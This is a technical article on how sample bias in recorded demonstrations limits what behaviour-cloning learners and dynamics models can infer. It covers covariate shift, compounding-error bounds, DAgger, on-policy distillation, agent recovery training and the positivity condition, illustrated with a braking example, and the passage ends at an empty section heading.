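# Sample bias in demonstration data: what a learner can and cannot infer from recorded behaviour

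## How a learner copies behaviour or models an environment from recorded demonstrations

Learning from demonstrations is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program learns from recordings of another person or program acting, such as a driver, a technician steering a robot arm by remote control, or a program playing a game. The learner can copy the behaviour, or it can work out how the environment responds to actions and use that knowledge to plan. Engineers use copying to train many vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements.

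Recordings come from particular people doing particular tasks in particular ways. Sample bias is any systematic difference between what those recordings contain and the circumstances in which the learner has to apply what it learned. Some sample bias does little harm, but some prevents the learner from answering certain questions, no matter how many hours of recordings are added. Which questions those are depends a good deal on whether the learner is copying behaviour or modelling an environment.

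### States, actions and policies

Both kinds of learner share a vocabulary, which comes from the Markov decision process, a mathematical description of an agent and an environment taking turns. A *state*, written $s$, is the situation in which the agent chooses: for a driver, say, the speed, the road surface and the gap to the car ahead. An *action*, $a$, is what the agent does there, such as pressing the brake gently or hard. The environment then moves to a next state, $s'$, with a probability that depends on $s$ and $a$. A *policy*, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy for a while produces a *trajectory*, the sequence $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1$ and so on, and a *demonstration* is a trajectory that someone has recorded for use as training data. (Usage varies: Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Imitation Learning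 Methods, Environments and Metrics*, reserve the word for a single state-action pair.)

A real robot rarely has the full state, because its cameras show only part of the scene and earlier frames can matter. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) therefore lets the policy depend on the assigned task and the whole history of observations and actions. The shorter notation uses $s$ for whatever information the learner has when it chooses an action. This causes no problem unless the demonstrator knows something the learner doesn't.

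### Two objectives from one set of recordings

Zhu shows that the same recorded trajectory, split into single steps, supplies the training data for both tasks. A learner that copies behaviour trains on state-action pairs $(s, a)$, and a model of the environment trains on triples $(s, a, s')$, which also include the next state.

*Behaviour cloning* trains a policy by supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's action. Its objective is

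$$\max_{\theta} \sum_{(s,a) \in D} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $D$ is the dataset, $\theta$ is the policy's adjustable numbers (usually the weights of a neural network), and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the action the demonstrator actually took. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, but the formula does not measure whether those actions were good. The logarithm turns a product of many probabilities into a sum and heavily penalizes giving a recorded action a probability near zero.

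A *dynamics model*, also known as a world model, predicts the next state from the current state and a chosen action:

$$\max_{\phi} \sum_{(s,a,s') \in D} \log p_\phi(s' \mid s, a)$$

The weights $\phi$ belong to this second model, and $p_\phi(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability it assigns to the state that actually followed. This model takes the action as an input instead of predicting it.

To see what these objectives leave open, imagine unlimited recordings from the same source. The sums turn into averages over the true distribution of the demonstrations, which Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, calls population objectives. Written as losses to minimise, they are

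$$L_{\text{copy}} = \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \pi_D(a \mid s)\,\bigl[-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\bigr]$$

$$L_{\text{dyn}} = \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \pi_D(a \mid s)\;\ell_\phi(s, a)$$

where $d(s)$ is the share of recorded steps that fall in state $s$, $\pi_D(a \mid s)$ is the share of those steps at which the demonstrators chose $a$, and $\ell_\phi(s,a)$ is the dynamics model's average loss when it predicts what follows that state and action. Each term carries the weight $d(s)\,\pi_D(a \mid s)$, which is simply how often the demonstrators produced that pair. If they never produced it, the weight is zero, and a wildly wrong prediction costs exactly as much as a perfect one. The pairs with positive weight form the *support* of the data. In Yu's formal version, the objective determines the best model only up to sets of probability zero.

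The two losses differ because a policy's probabilities in any given state must add up to one. In a state that was visited, any probability the copier gives to an action nobody took lowers the probability of the actions the demonstrators did take, which raises the loss. The copier can therefore make errors without raising its loss only in states the demonstrators never visited. A dynamics model's prediction for one action doesn't limit its prediction for another, so it can also be wrong about any untried action in a familiar state without raising its loss.

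A neural network will still produce an output for a missing pair by extrapolating from nearby examples. That output may be right, but training on the recordings can't correct it if it's wrong. Pairs with little weight in the average loss are also a problem. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a world model with 350 million parameters on video of simulated control tasks. The twenty largest tasks supplied 26% of the frames and the twenty smallest 0.7%, so errors on the smallest tasks barely affected the average loss. For four tasks, they mapped the density of the recordings and an indicator of the model's error. The errors clustered where recordings were sparse, especially around the edge of the visited region. Four maps are weak evidence on their own, but drawing evenly from all tasks during training also reduced the errors, with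 no change to the network's design.

### One hundred braking events

Suppose a carmaker has recorded 100 braking events. The road is either dry or icy, and the driver brakes either gently or hard.

| Road and braking | Events | What a copier can conclude | What a dynamics model can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, gentle | 40 | Drivers do this on about 80% of dry-road events | How the car slows, from 40 outcomes |
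| Dry, hard | 10 | Drivers do this on about 20% of dry-road events | How the car slows, more roughly, from 10 outcomes |
| Ice, gentle | 50 | Drivers did this every time on ice | How the car slows, from 50 outcomes |
| Ice, hard | 0 | Drivers avoid this; estimated probability zero | Nothing |

The copier's percentages are count ratios, 40 out of 50 and 10 out of 50. Gavenski and colleagues define the probability of an action in a set of demonstrations the same way, and they assign zero to any state-action pair missing from the set. Zero is therefore a valid estimate for the copier's empty cell, but the dynamics model's ratio for that cell is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

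The four cells have weights 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 and 0 in the losses. A copier that gave hard braking on ice a probability of 0.1 would have only 0.9 left for gentle braking, which would raise its loss by $0.5 \times (-\ln 0.9)$, or about 0.05. A dynamics model that predicted a dead stop within one metre after hard braking on ice would have no increase in loss, because that cell has weight 0.

How much this gap matters depends on what the carmaker wants. A learner that only has to brake like these drivers on these roads doesn't need to know what hard braking on ice would do. Designing an emergency-braking system, however, requires comparing gentle and hard braking on ice, and the 100 recordings include only gentle braking there. The recordings would be the same whether hard braking made the car slide or the anti-lock brakes stopped it sooner.

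Behaviour cloning fits what drivers did and ignores the outcomes. If half of the fifty gentle stops on ice had ended in a collision, it would produce the same policy.

### Where the bias gets in

Collecting demonstrations starts with choosing the demonstrators. *EgoVerse* (Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues, 2026) assembled first-person video of manual work by 2,087 people for training robots. Among the participating laboratories, people given identical instructions still differed consistently in timing, coordination and the paths their hands took. Pooling their demonstrations gives the learner a mixture of their policies, as Zhu notes, and the mixture can hide how individuals differ. For example, the 20% rate of hard braking on dry roads could mean that every driver brakes hard one time in five, or that one driver in five always does. *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, collected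 each task's 100 real-world demonstrations from four operators to reduce the influence of any one person's habits. This helps, though four is still not many people.

Slow video or awkward controls add habits to the recorded behaviour by making the operator overshoot, pause and correct. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) replaced up to 80 of 100 clean demonstrations with ones containing pauses and detours, then trained a policy on each mixture. With 80 replaced, the demonstrators' average wrist path was 21.5 centimetres longer and the trained robot's path was 19.4 centimetres longer, so the robot kept about 90% of the wasted movement.

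The tasks and places recorded are also a selection. Punamiya and colleagues gathered 1,965 tasks in 240 scenes, but they deliberately chose only tasks that a typical two-armed robot could manage, and the laboratories recorded theirs within a work area of roughly 40 by 60 centimetres. These limits are sensible for the purpose, but they mean that the laboratory recordings contain very little reaching across a room.

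After recording, someone decides which episodes to keep. The *RoboDojo* team inspected every trajectory for task completion, and the industrial partners in *EgoVerse* kept only segments dense with manipulation. This mostly helps a learner that copies behaviour, since it removes fumbling it would otherwise reproduce, but it also removes examples of failure that a dynamics model could learn from. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) adapted a video-predicting world model to a cup-moving task using only successful demonstrations, then gave it 71 action sequences that had failed on the physical arm. For 65 of them, the model's prediction looked more like success than failure. The measure used, a distance between images, was lenient. On a separate set of 15 failures, it counted 13 of the adapted model's predictions as successes, while a majority of human raters counted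 8.

Some selection happens for technical reasons, without anyone choosing it. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) uses demonstrations that people recorded with hand-held grippers. Software tracks each gripper's position from visual landmarks, and it can struggle in places with little visible texture. For a water-pouring task, discarding the recordings in which tracking failed removed about 2% of those made in a single environment and about 11% of those made across 32 environments. The remaining data probably somewhat underrepresents places with bare walls and plain tables.

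Finally, sensors don't capture every variable. In another Maniformer experiment, a block lay outside the robot's view, but the operator, standing in the room, could see it and reached with the nearer arm. The policy trained on those demonstrations chose the correct arm in 50% of trials, no better than chance. When operators first had the robot lean over and look, so that the block's position was recorded before the choice, the trained policy chose correctly every time.

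### More recordings from the same source

None of these problems is a shortage of data in the ordinary sense. Take the share of hard braking on dry roads, and suppose that it is $p$ among the kind of drivers who took part and $q$ among drivers in general. With $n$ independent dry-road recordings, the expected squared error of the estimate is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (p - q)^2$$

The first term is random error, which shrinks as $n$ grows, and the second is bias, which doesn't depend on $n$. If $p$ is 20% and $q$ is 35%, fifty recordings give a typical random error of 5.7 percentage points and a bias of 15 points. Five thousand recordings cut the random error to about 0.6 points, but the bias is still 15 points, so the carmaker becomes far more certain of a wrong estimate.

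An empty cell can belong to either term, and the count of zero doesn't show which. If drivers brake hard on ice 2% of the time, a sample of fifty icy events has about a 36% chance of including no hard braking, and a few hundred more recordings would very probably fill the gap. If their instructors taught them never to brake hard on ice, the cell will stay empty however many recordings are added.

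*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* reports a similar result from robot experiments that used 16 environments with four objects in each and varied the number of demonstrations from 64 to 6,400. Performance in new environments stopped improving at about 800 demonstrations. Adding environments and objects kept helping, roughly along a power law, and 32 environments with one object and 50 demonstrations apiece were enough for success rates of around 90% in unfamiliar places with unfamiliar objects. The variance of an average suggests why. With $M$ rooms and $K$ recordings in each, it is $\sigma_{\text{room}}^2/M + \sigma_{\text{rep}}^2/(MK)$, where $\sigma_{\text{room}}^2$ measures how much rooms differ and $\sigma_{\text{rep}}^2$ measures how much repetitions within a room differ. Raising $K$ shrinks only the second term. The first term is random error from the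 choice of rooms, but it acts like bias for someone who keeps recording in the same 16 rooms. If all the rooms are laboratories, recording in more laboratories won't make the data representative of kitchens.

Punamiya and colleagues likewise found diminishing returns from extra recordings in the same scenes and continued gains from new scenes. However, they measured error in predicting held-out human movements, and the scaling-law experimenters found that this sort of measure often fails to track how well a robot performs. *HubEgo-100K* (2026), a paper on first-person video of skilled work, provides better support. It describes an experiment that varied the number of training locations from 3 to 104 while holding the number of distinct samples fixed, so that extra samples could not explain any gain. Performance in unseen homes generally rose with the number of locations.

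Several separate problems follow, and a remedy for one often does nothing for another. A copier's own mistakes can carry it into states the demonstrators never reached, such as a skid. This is a covariate shift, a difference between the states in training and those in use. If nobody tried an action, such as braking hard on ice, the recordings don't determine its effects. Misleading cues accompany the demonstrator's action without causing it, like a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Hidden information influenced the driver but wasn't recorded by the sensors, such as a horn from behind. The drivers may also be unrepresentative, for example if they were all careful because an instructor was sitting beside them.

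## Situations the demonstrators never reached

Suppose the carmaker trains a copier to steer, using recordings of drivers who keep near the middle of their lane. The copier steers well there, but on one bend it turns the wheel slightly late. The car is now half a metre closer to the verge than any recorded driver was, so the copier has to extrapolate and is more likely to make another error. A driver who made the same mistake would steer back, but careful drivers seldom make it, so the recordings contain few examples of steering back.

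The learner's own actions cause this covariate shift, which makes it easy to miss. Testing the copier on held-out recordings won't reveal it, because a driver produced every state in those recordings too. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, describe a car approaching a yellow light. In the recordings, the previous action predicts the current one almost perfectly, since braking usually follows braking, and the copier comes to rely on it. One mistaken touch of the brake then becomes an input to the next decision, and the car keeps braking. (Spencer and colleagues regard this as covariate shift, while other researchers blame causal confusion.)

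### How the loss grows with the length of the task

Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the copier chooses a different action from the demonstrator in a state the demonstrator would reach. A task has $T$ steps (many papers write $H$, for horizon), and each bad step costs at most 1. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short version of the standard worst-case argument. The first error comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. If the copier never gets back on track, it loses that step and all the later ones, $T-t+1$ in total. The expected loss is therefore

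$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

which is of order $\varepsilon T^2$, though it can never exceed $T$. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the copier loses about 4.9 steps of a 100-step task, 18.8 steps of a 200-step task and 368 steps of a 1,000-step task. If each error spoiled only its own step, the losses would be 0.1, 0.2 and 1.

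The argument assumes that recovery is impossible and that $\varepsilon$ stays the same as tasks get longer. It also uses the error rate in the demonstrator's states, which behaviour cloning reduces. If the copier had an error rate of $\varepsilon$ in the states it reaches itself, its expected number of errors would be only $\varepsilon T$. If a single wrong action also adds at most $u$ to the loss when the expert takes over afterwards, the total loss is at most $u\varepsilon T$. The value of $u$ is small for a slight drift in an empty lane and large for a dropped glass.

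None of this explains where $\varepsilon$ comes from. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that in the standard example of quadratic loss, a copier makes no errors after seeing one demonstration. To find the loss that no learner can avoid, they had to count the states that a finite set of demonstrations leaves out.

### Counting the missing states

If a state appears in a fraction $p$ of demonstrations, the probability that $N$ independent demonstrations all miss it is $(1-p)^N$. For $p = 0.001$ and $N = 1000$, this is about 0.37, and reducing it to 0.05 takes about 3,000 demonstrations.

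Missing one rare state hardly matters, but there may be a great many rare states. Suppose every drive includes exactly one of 1,000 equally likely awkward situations, such as a mattress in the road or a cyclist riding the wrong way. A thousand recorded drives will leave out about 368 of them, and the next drive has a 37% chance of including one of those missing situations.

More generally, let $p_s$ be the probability that the demonstrator is in state $s$ at a given step. The chance that this step falls in a state missing from the recordings is

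$$\sum_s p_s(1-p_s)^N$$

Each term is largest when $p_s$ is about $1/N$, because rarer states contribute little and more common ones are usually recorded. The term is then about $0.37/N$, so with $|S|$ states the total is at most roughly $0.37\,|S|/N$. Adding recordings covers the more common states first and leaves the rarer ones unseen.

Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, use this count to explain the growth in loss. If each step carries a risk of order $|S|/N$, the chance of having gone wrong by step $t$ can be as high as $|S|t/N$. Adding this up over a task in which the learner never recovers gives a loss of order

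$$\frac{|S|\,T^2}{N}$$

The 2020 paper proves that behaviour cloning achieves this rate when the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state at a given step. It also proves that no algorithm can do better in the worst case if the dynamics are unknown. In a state missing from the demonstrations, the learner doesn't know what the demonstrator would do or what its own actions would lead to.

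A learner that knows the dynamics can do better. The 2020 paper gives an algorithm that copies the demonstrator in recorded states and, in the others, picks actions that make its overall pattern of visited states resemble the demonstrator's. Its loss is at most of order $|S|T^{3/2}/N$. For a 100-step task that is a tenfold improvement, ignoring constants, and the 2021 paper proves that no algorithm can lower the exponent of 3/2 in general. However, the algorithm needs the true dynamics, for example from an accurate simulator. A dynamics model trained on the same demonstrations would be least reliable in the unrecorded states, where the learner has no actions to copy.

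### When longer tasks do no extra harm

These rates made behaviour cloning look like a poor choice for long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that it can avoid growth with $T$ altogether. With probability at least $1-\delta$, their copier falls short of the demonstrator's expected reward by at most

$$\frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}$$

where $R$ is the largest total reward available in an episode and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses among. The length of the task doesn't appear, provided that several conditions hold:

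- Training uses the logarithmic loss, as in the behaviour-cloning objective given earlier. Simply counting mismatched actions isn't enough.
- The learner's set of possible policies includes the demonstrator's policy.
- The policy uses the same adjustable numbers at every step, so that $|\Pi|$ doesn't grow with $T$.
- The total reward $R$ doesn't grow with $T$, as when only finishing the task counts. If each step can earn up to 1, then $R = T$ and the loss grows linearly.
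- The demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state. With a demonstrator whose choices vary, the shortfall generally shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{N}$.

The proof compares whole episodes instead of single steps. The copier and the demonstrator pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same along the copier's path as along the demonstrator's, which the recordings show. The copier loses reward only in episodes with a disagreement, and at most $R$ in each. Minimising the logarithmic loss fits the probabilities of entire recorded episodes, and the error of that fit shrinks as $1/N$ however long the episodes are.

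This is consistent with the result of Rajaraman and colleagues, whose demonstrators may follow a different rule at every step. In that case, $\ln|\Pi|$ grows in proportion to $T$, and the rate is quadratic again. A driver who brakes for the same reasons throughout a drive is closer to the case that Foster and colleagues studied.

Foster and colleagues also tested the prediction on a simulated two-legged walker and the Atari game BeamRider. They trained an expert by reinforcement learning, recorded it, and varied the length of the episodes, rescaling rewards so that length alone couldn't change the score. As episodes got longer, the copier's shortfall stayed level for the walker and shrank slightly for the game.

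### Continuous actions

The proof requires the copier to match the demonstrator's action exactly, with high probability. This is feasible when choosing whether to brake, but a copied steering angle is almost never exactly right. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which $n$ samples are enough to learn a smooth function to an error of about $1/n$, yet the probability of an exact match stays at zero. Rounding the actions to a grid makes exact matches possible, but the rounding errors can compound.

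Their main result is a family of control problems in which the error in use over $T$ steps is at least of order $1.05^T$ times the error achievable on the demonstrator's states, until it reaches a fixed ceiling. That factor is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. The problems look easy because the demonstrator is smooth and deterministic and the systems are stable, meaning that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially.

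The difficulty arises when there are two possible systems, each with its own demonstrator, and too few recordings to tell which system the learner is in. Each demonstrator keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other. A learner that copies accurately therefore destabilises one of them, and its small errors then grow at every step. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it wouldn't be copying. The result covers every method that learns only from demonstrations, including offline reinforcement learning, as long as the resulting policy is smooth, depends only on the current state and adds no noise that varies with the state. If the system itself may be unstable, the result holds for every kind of policy.

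In a simulation of one such system, ordinary behaviour cloning drifted badly. Policies that generate actions with a diffusion model, a kind of neural network that turns random noise into a sample, did better. They improved again when they carried out four or eight actions before choosing more. All the policies eventually did worse than random actions, which didn't feed errors back into the system.

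In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove that two common practices in robotics can prevent the exponential growth of errors. The simpler one is to predict a sequence of actions and carry it out without checking the state in between, so that errors within the sequence can't influence one another. This works if the system is stable without feedback, as a robot arm roughly is when a low-level controller tracks the positions it receives. For systems that aren't, the person collecting the data can add random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations. The noise pushes the system slightly off course, and the recordings then include the expert's corrections. In a simulated running task, adding enough noise worked as well as methods that consult the expert repeatedly.

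The exponential result describes the worst case, and many real tasks are milder. The two-legged walker in the experiments by Foster and colleagues also had continuous actions, but the policy trained to copy it showed no growth in loss. For a new robot, though, good accuracy on held-out demonstrations can't rule out the worst case.

### Three regimes

Foster and colleagues assume the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy. In practice it may not be able to, perhaps because its network is too small or its cameras miss something. Spencer and colleagues sort problems by whether this assumption holds and by whether the demonstrators visit the states the learner will reach. To keep the analysis simple, they assume unlimited demonstrations.

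| Regime | Can the learner represent the demonstrator's policy? | Do the demonstrators visit every state the learner reaches? | Loss from behaviour cloning | What brings the loss down to order $\varepsilon T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Falls to zero | Nothing more is needed |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, if only rarely | At most the smaller of $Cu\varepsilon T$ and $\varepsilon T^2$ | A simulator |
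| Hard | No | No | Up to order $\varepsilon T^2$ | Further questions to the expert |

In the Goldilocks regime, $C$ is the largest ratio between how often the learner visits a state and how often the demonstrators do. If drivers spend one step in 1,000 near the verge, the copier spends one in 20, and no other state has a larger ratio, then $C$ is 50. Over 1,000 steps, with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $u = 1$, the bound on the loss is 50, compared with 1 if the errors didn't compound. The recordings do contain examples of steering back from the verge, but so few that training makes the copier more accurate in mid-lane and less accurate near the verge. An engineer can run the copier in a simulator to see where it goes, then give the rare recordings from those places more weight in the training loss.

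Spencer and colleagues speculate that many real problems fall into this middle regime. They found that the usual test problems are in the easy regime, with plain behaviour cloning doing very well. Success on those benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about how a method will do on harder problems. Even in the easy regime, a finite number of demonstrations will miss some states.

### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

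Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed the best-known remedy, Dataset Aggregation or DAgger, in 2011. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, set out its steps:

1. Let the learner act. In early rounds the expert takes a share $\beta$ of the actions, and this share shrinks towards zero over later rounds.
2. In every state reached, ask the expert what it would do there, whether or not it was the one acting.
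3. Add these states and the expert's answers to all the earlier data.
4. Retrain the policy on the pooled data and start again.

In symbols, round $i$ extends the dataset to

$$D_{i+1} = D_i \cup \{(s, a_E) : s \text{ reached in round } i,\; a_E \sim \pi_E(\cdot \mid s)\}$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. When the copier drifts towards the verge, the expert's answer is to steer back, which is the example that the original recordings lacked. Training now reduces the error rate in the learner's own states, so the loss is of order $u\varepsilon T$.

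This is demanding for the expert, who must be available throughout training and judge situations that someone else created. A human driver would have to say how far to turn the wheel while the car does something different, without feeling the effect of the answer. A half-trained policy also has to be allowed to drive. Zhang and colleagues found that DAgger could do worse than simple noise on a simulated humanoid, because the poor early policies collected unhelpful states.

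DAgger doesn't help everywhere either. The worst-case rate of $|S|T^2/N$ holds even for a learner that can query the expert during $N$ episodes, because mistakes in the worst-case example are irreversible and the expert's advice comes too late. DAgger can beat copying when mistakes are easy to correct, but Foster and colleagues show that it has no general advantage if their conditions hold. It is most clearly useful when the learner can't fully represent the expert's policy.

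### Language models that train on a teacher's text

Developers often train a small language model, the student, on text written by a larger one, the teacher. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or a fragment of one. During training, the teacher wrote the text in every state. In use, the student continues its own text, including any mistakes it has made. Language-model researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

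Tokens are discrete, the loss is logarithmic and the same network predicts every token, so several of the conditions set by Foster and colleagues hold. But a small student usually can't reproduce everything a large teacher does, and the teacher's choices are partly random, so many students probably fall outside the easy regime.

On-policy distillation trains the student on its own text. The student writes an answer to a prompt, the teacher assigns a probability to each token in it, and training lowers the average, over many such answers, of

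$$\sum_t \bigl[\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_E(a_t \mid s_t)\bigr]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_E$ is the teacher, $a_t$ is the token the student generated at position $t$, and $s_t$ is the prompt together with the student's text up to that point. The sum is large when the student assigns high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher.

In *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used on-policy distillation to repair models compressed to an average of fewer than three bits per weight. They first trained the compressed models on fixed text. Across four models and two levels of compression, this restored 82% of the original performance on short questions but only 35% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems that need long answers. In the smallest model, at the milder compression, 70% of the MATH-500 answers they examined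 ended in repetition, compared with 12% for the original model. On-policy distillation cut that share to 17% and raised accuracy from 10.4% to 24.2%, close to the original's 27.2%.

They also compared on-policy distillation with further training on the teacher's answers, using the same starting models, prompts and number of training steps. On-policy distillation scored higher in all 16 comparisons. In the clearest case, a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 45.6% on MATH-500 after on-policy distillation and 23.2% after further training on the teacher's answers. However, their version of on-policy distillation also rewarded correct answers, and the training on the teacher's answers didn't, so the change of states can't account for the whole difference.

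The teacher can also face unfamiliar states when it has to continue student text that has gone badly wrong. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, found that the teacher's predictions on student text moved further from its predictions on its own text as answers got longer. They take this as a sign of poor guidance, though some of the gap may be an appropriate response to the student's mistakes. Their method lets the student continue through small errors. When the teacher assigns too low a probability to a step, it writes a correction from the last sound step. The training text includes the student's error followed by the correction. This improved reasoning scores by about 3% on average.

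### Agents that learn from their own failures

An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many turns, for instance by running commands and reading the results. If it makes a wrong edit in an early turn, it has to work with the changed files later. Li and colleagues applied DAgger to agents that fix software bugs, with a 30-billion-parameter model as the teacher. They chose at random whether the student or the teacher acted at each turn, and the teacher acted less often as training went on. The teacher supplied a label for every turn.

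On 466 real faults from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the 4-billion-parameter student fixed 27.3% after DAgger training, 22.9% after training on the teacher's successful runs and 23.4% after on-policy distillation. The gap between DAgger and teacher runs isn't large, at about 20 faults, but an 8-billion-parameter student showed a similar pattern, fixing 29.8%, 23.4% and 26.2% respectively. Keeping only successful runs may also have held back the students trained on them. According to research cited in *LLM4Cov* (2026), a paper on agents that write test programs, this filtering over-represents easy cases.

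Li and colleagues also measured how far the 4-billion-parameter student's predictions differed from the teacher's in states the student had reached. When the student was trained only on teacher runs, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. This is more direct evidence of covariate shift than the success rates, because it compares the two models in the states where the shift should appear.

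Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, had an expert model review each student's own runs and correct the incorrect turns. In their full method, the expert also explained each mistake, and the student learned to produce both the explanation and the corrected action. They tested it on WebShop, a simulated online store, and on airline and retail customer service tasks from τ²-Bench. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

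| Task and student | Before training | Copying the expert's runs | Corrected actions | Corrections with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1 | 19.1 | 54.6 | 65.3 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1 | 16.4 | 59.2 | 62.6 |
| WebShop, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3 | 15.0 | 31.6 | 58.9 |
| τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5 | 50.4 | 35.9 | 46.6 |
| τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4 | 53.8 | 49.7 | 52.1 |
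| τ²-Bench, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8 | 53.3 | 52.1 | 60.3 |

On WebShop, copying the expert's runs made every student worse, even though the expert completed 53.1% of the tasks. The students kept searching for products until they ran out of turns. They may have been lost in unfamiliar states, though there could be other causes. On τ²-Bench, copying helped all three students, and for the two Gemma models it beat the full method. Mixing demonstrations from a clean start with corrections worked best for those two models, so they still learned something from the demonstrations that they didn't learn from the corrections.

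The expert in these experiments had information that the students lacked, such as reference solutions. When the expert didn't have this information, the trained students' success rate on τ²-Bench fell by 7.5 percentage points on average. An expert that can do a task well from the start may still need help judging someone else's half-finished attempt.

In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to rescue its own failed attempts at tasks in a Linux terminal. They ran a 9-billion-parameter model, saved the state of the machine after each failure, and had a stronger model continue from there. They told the stronger model that the attempt had failed but not why. They kept about 10,000 successful rescues and used 6,000 of them as demonstrations.

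A fixed collection of failures goes out of date as the agent improves, so the next stage trained it by reinforcement learning on new ones. The agent attempted each task 16 times. The researchers saved one of the failed attempts, and the agent later made 16 attempts to recover from that same point, earning a reward for completing the task. It practised on the most recent failures first.

The original model completed 20.2% of the tasks in the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark. The demonstrations raised this to 25.8%, and reinforcement learning with recovery attempts raised it to 34.8%, compared with 28.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent still failed to recover from most of its errors, except for mistakes in using commands. It recovered from at most 32% of errors in planning, implementation, checking and time management.

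## Actions the demonstrators never tried

Expert corrections and practice at recovering from mistakes both add new states to the data, but they reveal little about actions that nobody takes. If the carmaker asks an expert what to do on an icy bend, the expert will say to brake gently, as the drivers did in all fifty recordings on ice. Asking about a thousand more icy bends would add no information about hard braking.

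To learn from recordings what an action does, a learner needs demonstrators who sometimes took it. The formal condition, *positivity*, is

$$\pi_D(a \mid s) > 0$$

for every state $s$ and action $a$ whose effect the learner has to know. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, matches this probability to the propensity in causal inference, which is the chance that someone with a given history receives a given treatment. If doctors never prescribe a drug to patients over eighty, their records can't show what it does to such patients.

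A learner that only copies the demonstrators has nothing to imitate in a state they never reached, but in a familiar state it doesn't need to know what an untried action would do. A driver who always does the same thing in the same state is ideal to copy. However, in every state, all of that driver's possible actions except one violate positivity, the condition that each action has some chance of being taken.

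Besides positivity, Yu requires that the recorded outcome be the same one that would follow if someone set the action from outside, and that no hidden variable influenced both the choice of action and the outcome.

### Two worlds with the same recordings

It is tempting to think that a better method could fill the empty cell in the braking table. The argument that it can't has four premises:

1. Two worlds are possible. In one, hard braking on ice is safe and stops the car sooner. In the other, the car skids.
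2. The worlds are otherwise alike. Gentle braking on ice has the same effect in both, and so does either kind of braking on a dry road.
3. The drivers behave identically in both worlds and never brake hard on ice.
4. The learner has only the recordings to go on.

In world $w$, the probability of recording a particular trajectory is

$$P_w(s_0, a_0, s_1, \ldots) = \rho(s_0) \prod_t \pi_D(a_t \mid s_t)\, p_w(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

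where $\rho$ gives the probabilities of the starting states and $p_w$ describes the dynamics of that world. The two worlds differ only in the factor $p_w$ for hard braking on ice. Any trajectory that includes hard braking on ice also has a factor $\pi_D = 0$, so its probability is zero in both. Every other trajectory has the same probability in both, and therefore so does every possible dataset, however large.

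A learner that receives the same data in each world makes the same prediction, or the same spread of predictions if its training involves chance. Its prediction for hard braking on ice will therefore be wrong in at least one of the worlds. A bigger network doesn't help, because the argument applies to any learning method.

Yu proves this with an even smaller example, which has one situation, two actions (0 and 1) and two possible environments. The demonstrator always chooses action 0, which produces outcome 0 in both environments. Action 1 would produce outcome 0 in the first environment and outcome 1 in the second. The recordings from both environments therefore contain only action 0 followed by outcome 0.

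The first premise is open to challenge. An engineer who understands anti-lock brakes may be able to rule out one of the worlds. Structural assumptions of this kind allow a learner to extrapolate, but they come from outside the recordings.

One could also dispute the third premise. Perhaps the drivers avoid braking hard on ice because they know the car would skid, in which case their avoidance is evidence that it would. But the learner can use that evidence only if it knows why they avoid braking hard. People who learned to drive in cars without anti-lock brakes might brake gently on ice whether or not their current car would skid.

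### What one trial is worth

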